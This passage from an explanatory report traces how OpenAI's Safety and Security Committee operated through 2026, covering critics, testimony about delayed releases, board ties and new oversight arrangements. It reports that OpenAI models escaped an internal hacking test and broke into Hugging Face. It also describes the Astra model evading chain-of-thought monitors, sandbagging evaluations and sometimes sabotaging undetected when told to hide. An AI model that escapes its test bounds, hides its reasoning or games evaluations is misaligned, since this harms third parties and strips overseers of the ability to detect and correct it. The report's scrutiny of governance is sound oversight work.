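Not For Private Gain also feared that the nonprofit's financial stake might lead the committee to favour speed when the public needed caution. The nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

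The warrant probably influences any single release less than the campaign feared. OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires after 15 years, so a delay of a few months in 2026 need not affect it much, though a serious accident could. The money would go to the nonprofit, not to its directors personally, and clause 8 forbids the committee to consider it. But the warrant gives the nonprofit another reason to want very fast growth, on top of its ordinary shares, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many extra shares the nonprofit could receive.

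### Harsher critics

Others thought the conditions did not fix the underlying problem. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. It cited Blue Cross of California, whose conversion in the 1990s put more than $3 billion in stock into two foundations. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, told CalMatters that the shared directors created "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity saw no meaningful change in the company's influence over the nonprofit. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said the committee needed more independence. The agreements only partly address these objections. They keep one person off the company's board, with a promise to remove one more.

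Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the terms provided for a "pretty active role" for the committee, but he wanted to see who its members would be and how they would relate to OpenAI.

Musk, who runs a competing AI company, was suing to block the restructuring. His lawyer Marc Toberoff called the agreements a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). That description is hard to reconcile with Delaware's review, which took more than a year and involved outside lawyers and financial advisers.

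Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, though it was soon reversed. Kolter would not discuss the committee's record, so Weissman's charge went unanswered in the committee's case until Kolter testified in court in May 2026.

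## How the committee used its powers and was tested in 2026

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and had many other times held up a model just by asking for information or more data "prior to final review". Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, adds that Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Six months before testifying, he had refused to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

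There is no public information on which models the committee delayed, or on when, for how long and why it delayed them. The dates matter because the committee would have imposed any delay before October 2025 under a resolution that OpenAI's board could change, not under the agreements with the two states.

Kolter's mention of a "final review" may be as important as the two requests. It suggests that some models waited for the committee before release, though OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require this. If waiting was already the custom before the restructuring, it strengthens the committee's approval right, because the California memorandum ties that right to earlier practice.

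Not For Private Gain counts the testimony as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the clause on halting releases. The testimony does show that the committee can slow a launch when management cooperates. Kolter described no case in which management refused, so as far as the public knows, the committee's power to overrule the company remains untested.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

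According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and OpenAI's on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. Not For Private Gain says the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. An alert that the on-call staff considered minor would not normally reach a board. But one OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and the committee would need to hear about a series of such incidents.

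The committee's involvement after the break-in is better documented. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was imposing strict infrastructure controls that slowed research somewhat, and was regularly briefing the committee on them. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). OpenAI also promised to go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

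OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

In these statements, OpenAI did not specify whether "oversight" meant that the committee set the questions and chose the advisers, or that it received progress reports. This matters because the review had to examine decisions by the company's own managers. If the committee had known about the earlier warnings, the review would also have had to examine how its members responded.

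The incident also exposed a limit in the restructuring agreements. The more capable of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee could not have prevented the break-in by blocking a launch. It would have had to stop or restrict an internal test. The agreements do not expressly give it that power, though its approval right may extend that far.

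### Astra: a pause and a release

Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing a major new model, Astra, which it said had played no part in the incident. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make its systems more secure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still delaying its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

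On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in the Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI released it two days later, initially restricting the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident, and planted tempting targets outside the assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In other tests, which used tricks to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and Sol refused 59%.

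But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for misconduct partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide.

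OpenAI did not mention the committee in either post, although a safety committee exists to weigh this kind of trade-off. It described the pause, the restart and the release as its own decisions. OpenAI had promised in 2024 to brief the committee on every major release, so members probably saw the results. The posts don't show whether they approved the launch, asked for any of the safeguards or had a say in restarting training.

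### What Not For Private Gain found in September

Not For Private Gain published its assessment that month, before Christiano's appointment. It went through the restructuring agreements clause by clause and rated OpenAI's compliance from public information. These are its ratings for the conditions that bear most directly on the committee:

| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directors decide safety questions by the mission alone | Potentially noncompliant | Incidents over the past year, including Hugging Face |
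| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| The committee can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| The company gives the nonprofit staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff for oversight |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Nobody designated, with the deadline in late October |
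| The company reports each year on its mission | To be determined | No report yet |

The campaign's complaint about staff has the most support. The nonprofit had no chief executive and made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it announced were for grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have been describing its oversight role. Company employees may also help the committee under the unpublished services agreement. Still, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full time for the directors who are supposed to check the company.

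In July OpenAI added David Vélez, who leads the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who leads the bank BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers large enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. The campaign counted six of the ten directors, including Vélez and Vince, as having commercial ties. Without those two, the count would have been four out of eight. Both men have a business relationship to protect if the nonprofit's board ever has to confront the company, though being a customer does not necessarily make a director favour hasty releases, since banks have good reason to want secure models. Under the agreements, the company's own board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

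The campaign also objected to OpenAI's handling of its safety policies. In May the company had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own published framework. Not For Private Gain called the new policy "watered-down". The policy leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level, mostly covers models released outside the company, and makes consulting outside experts optional.

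When OpenAI (2026) introduced the new policy, it described the two differently, writing that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Both descriptions can be true. OpenAI has not withdrawn its stronger promises, but if they appear only in the voluntary policy, California cannot fine the company under this provision for breaking them, which leaves more of the enforcement to the committee.

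The Preparedness Framework was out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had last updated it in April 2025, so it did not reflect the restructuring or the committee's power to require safeguards. It also did not specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain said OpenAI was improvising its protections, but gave the company credit for announcing in August that it would rewrite the framework.

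### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI aligned with human interests. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body where he has worked on testing advanced models.

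Christiano said he joined because he expects AI to take over AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. Each improvement would then supply more and better automated researchers that could make further improvements. He thinks this loop could produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade, resulting in AI far more capable than people.

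He is also concerned that developers train AI agents to maximize reward. Researchers have long thought that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano believes recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely. He presented them as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

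OpenAI therefore has an overseer who does not believe the company or the industry is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that developers should slow down where necessary. He was also encouraged that the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders took the problem seriously.

Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His reputation may still lend OpenAI credibility, and outsiders cannot apply his test to the committee because it keeps its proceedings confidential.

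He also works for CAISI, where he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's evaluations from his tie to the company, but it also means he can no longer help with much of the work he had been doing there.

### The dismissed employees' letter

In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI had dismissed the three safety and alignment employees a week earlier. They also appealed to the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

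The three denied leaking information for a news article about AI designs that are harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked with outside organisations and, according to the letter, followed the company's rules at the time. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove that access, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three did not give OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them, so the letter covers only one side of the dispute.

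The dismissals affected work that the committee was overseeing. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part. If safety staff become reluctant to speak, the committee's members will hear about fewer problems. The only evidence that staff have become reluctant comes from the three former employees. It is unclear whether the committee could have intervened, which depends on whether dismissing safety researchers counts as a company action "relating to safety and security".

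Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside experts, keep its promise to bring independent auditors into the company, and stop pursuing developments that make models harder to monitor. OpenAI had already released a model, Astra, that was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The committee could enforce the last request, at least in part, by blocking the release of other such models.

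### Outside assessors

On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

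Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors. According to Apollo's explanation of its publishing rights, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

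The pilot could help the committee even if its members have no formal role in it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which members could compare with what management has told them. Members would also learn where OpenAI had limited the assessors' work.

### Members and deadlines at the end of 2026

The four members named in September 2024 (Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) were still on the nonprofit's board in September 2026. If all four are also still on the committee, it has five members including Christiano. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the nonprofit's board, while the other three are also directors of the company. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote to stop a release.

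Christiano also appears to satisfy the condition that, by late October 2026, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board, since he attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer. The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to the commitments made during the states' reviews but did not say that he was filling that seat. The condition is meant to give the nonprofit another director with no duties to the company, and a newcomer does that at least as well as someone who has just left the company's board. The California memorandum refers to a "current" director, but reading this to require someone who was already on the board in 2025 would be strained. Not For Private Gain reads the clause as requiring only "at least one" nonprofit-only director besides the committee's chair.

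OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around the same time, but it had not appeared when the campaign Not For Private Gain wrote in September. The campaign wanted OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed releases, what resources the committee had, and how it had learned of the incidents that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The campaign also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The agreements do not oblige OpenAI to answer these questions.
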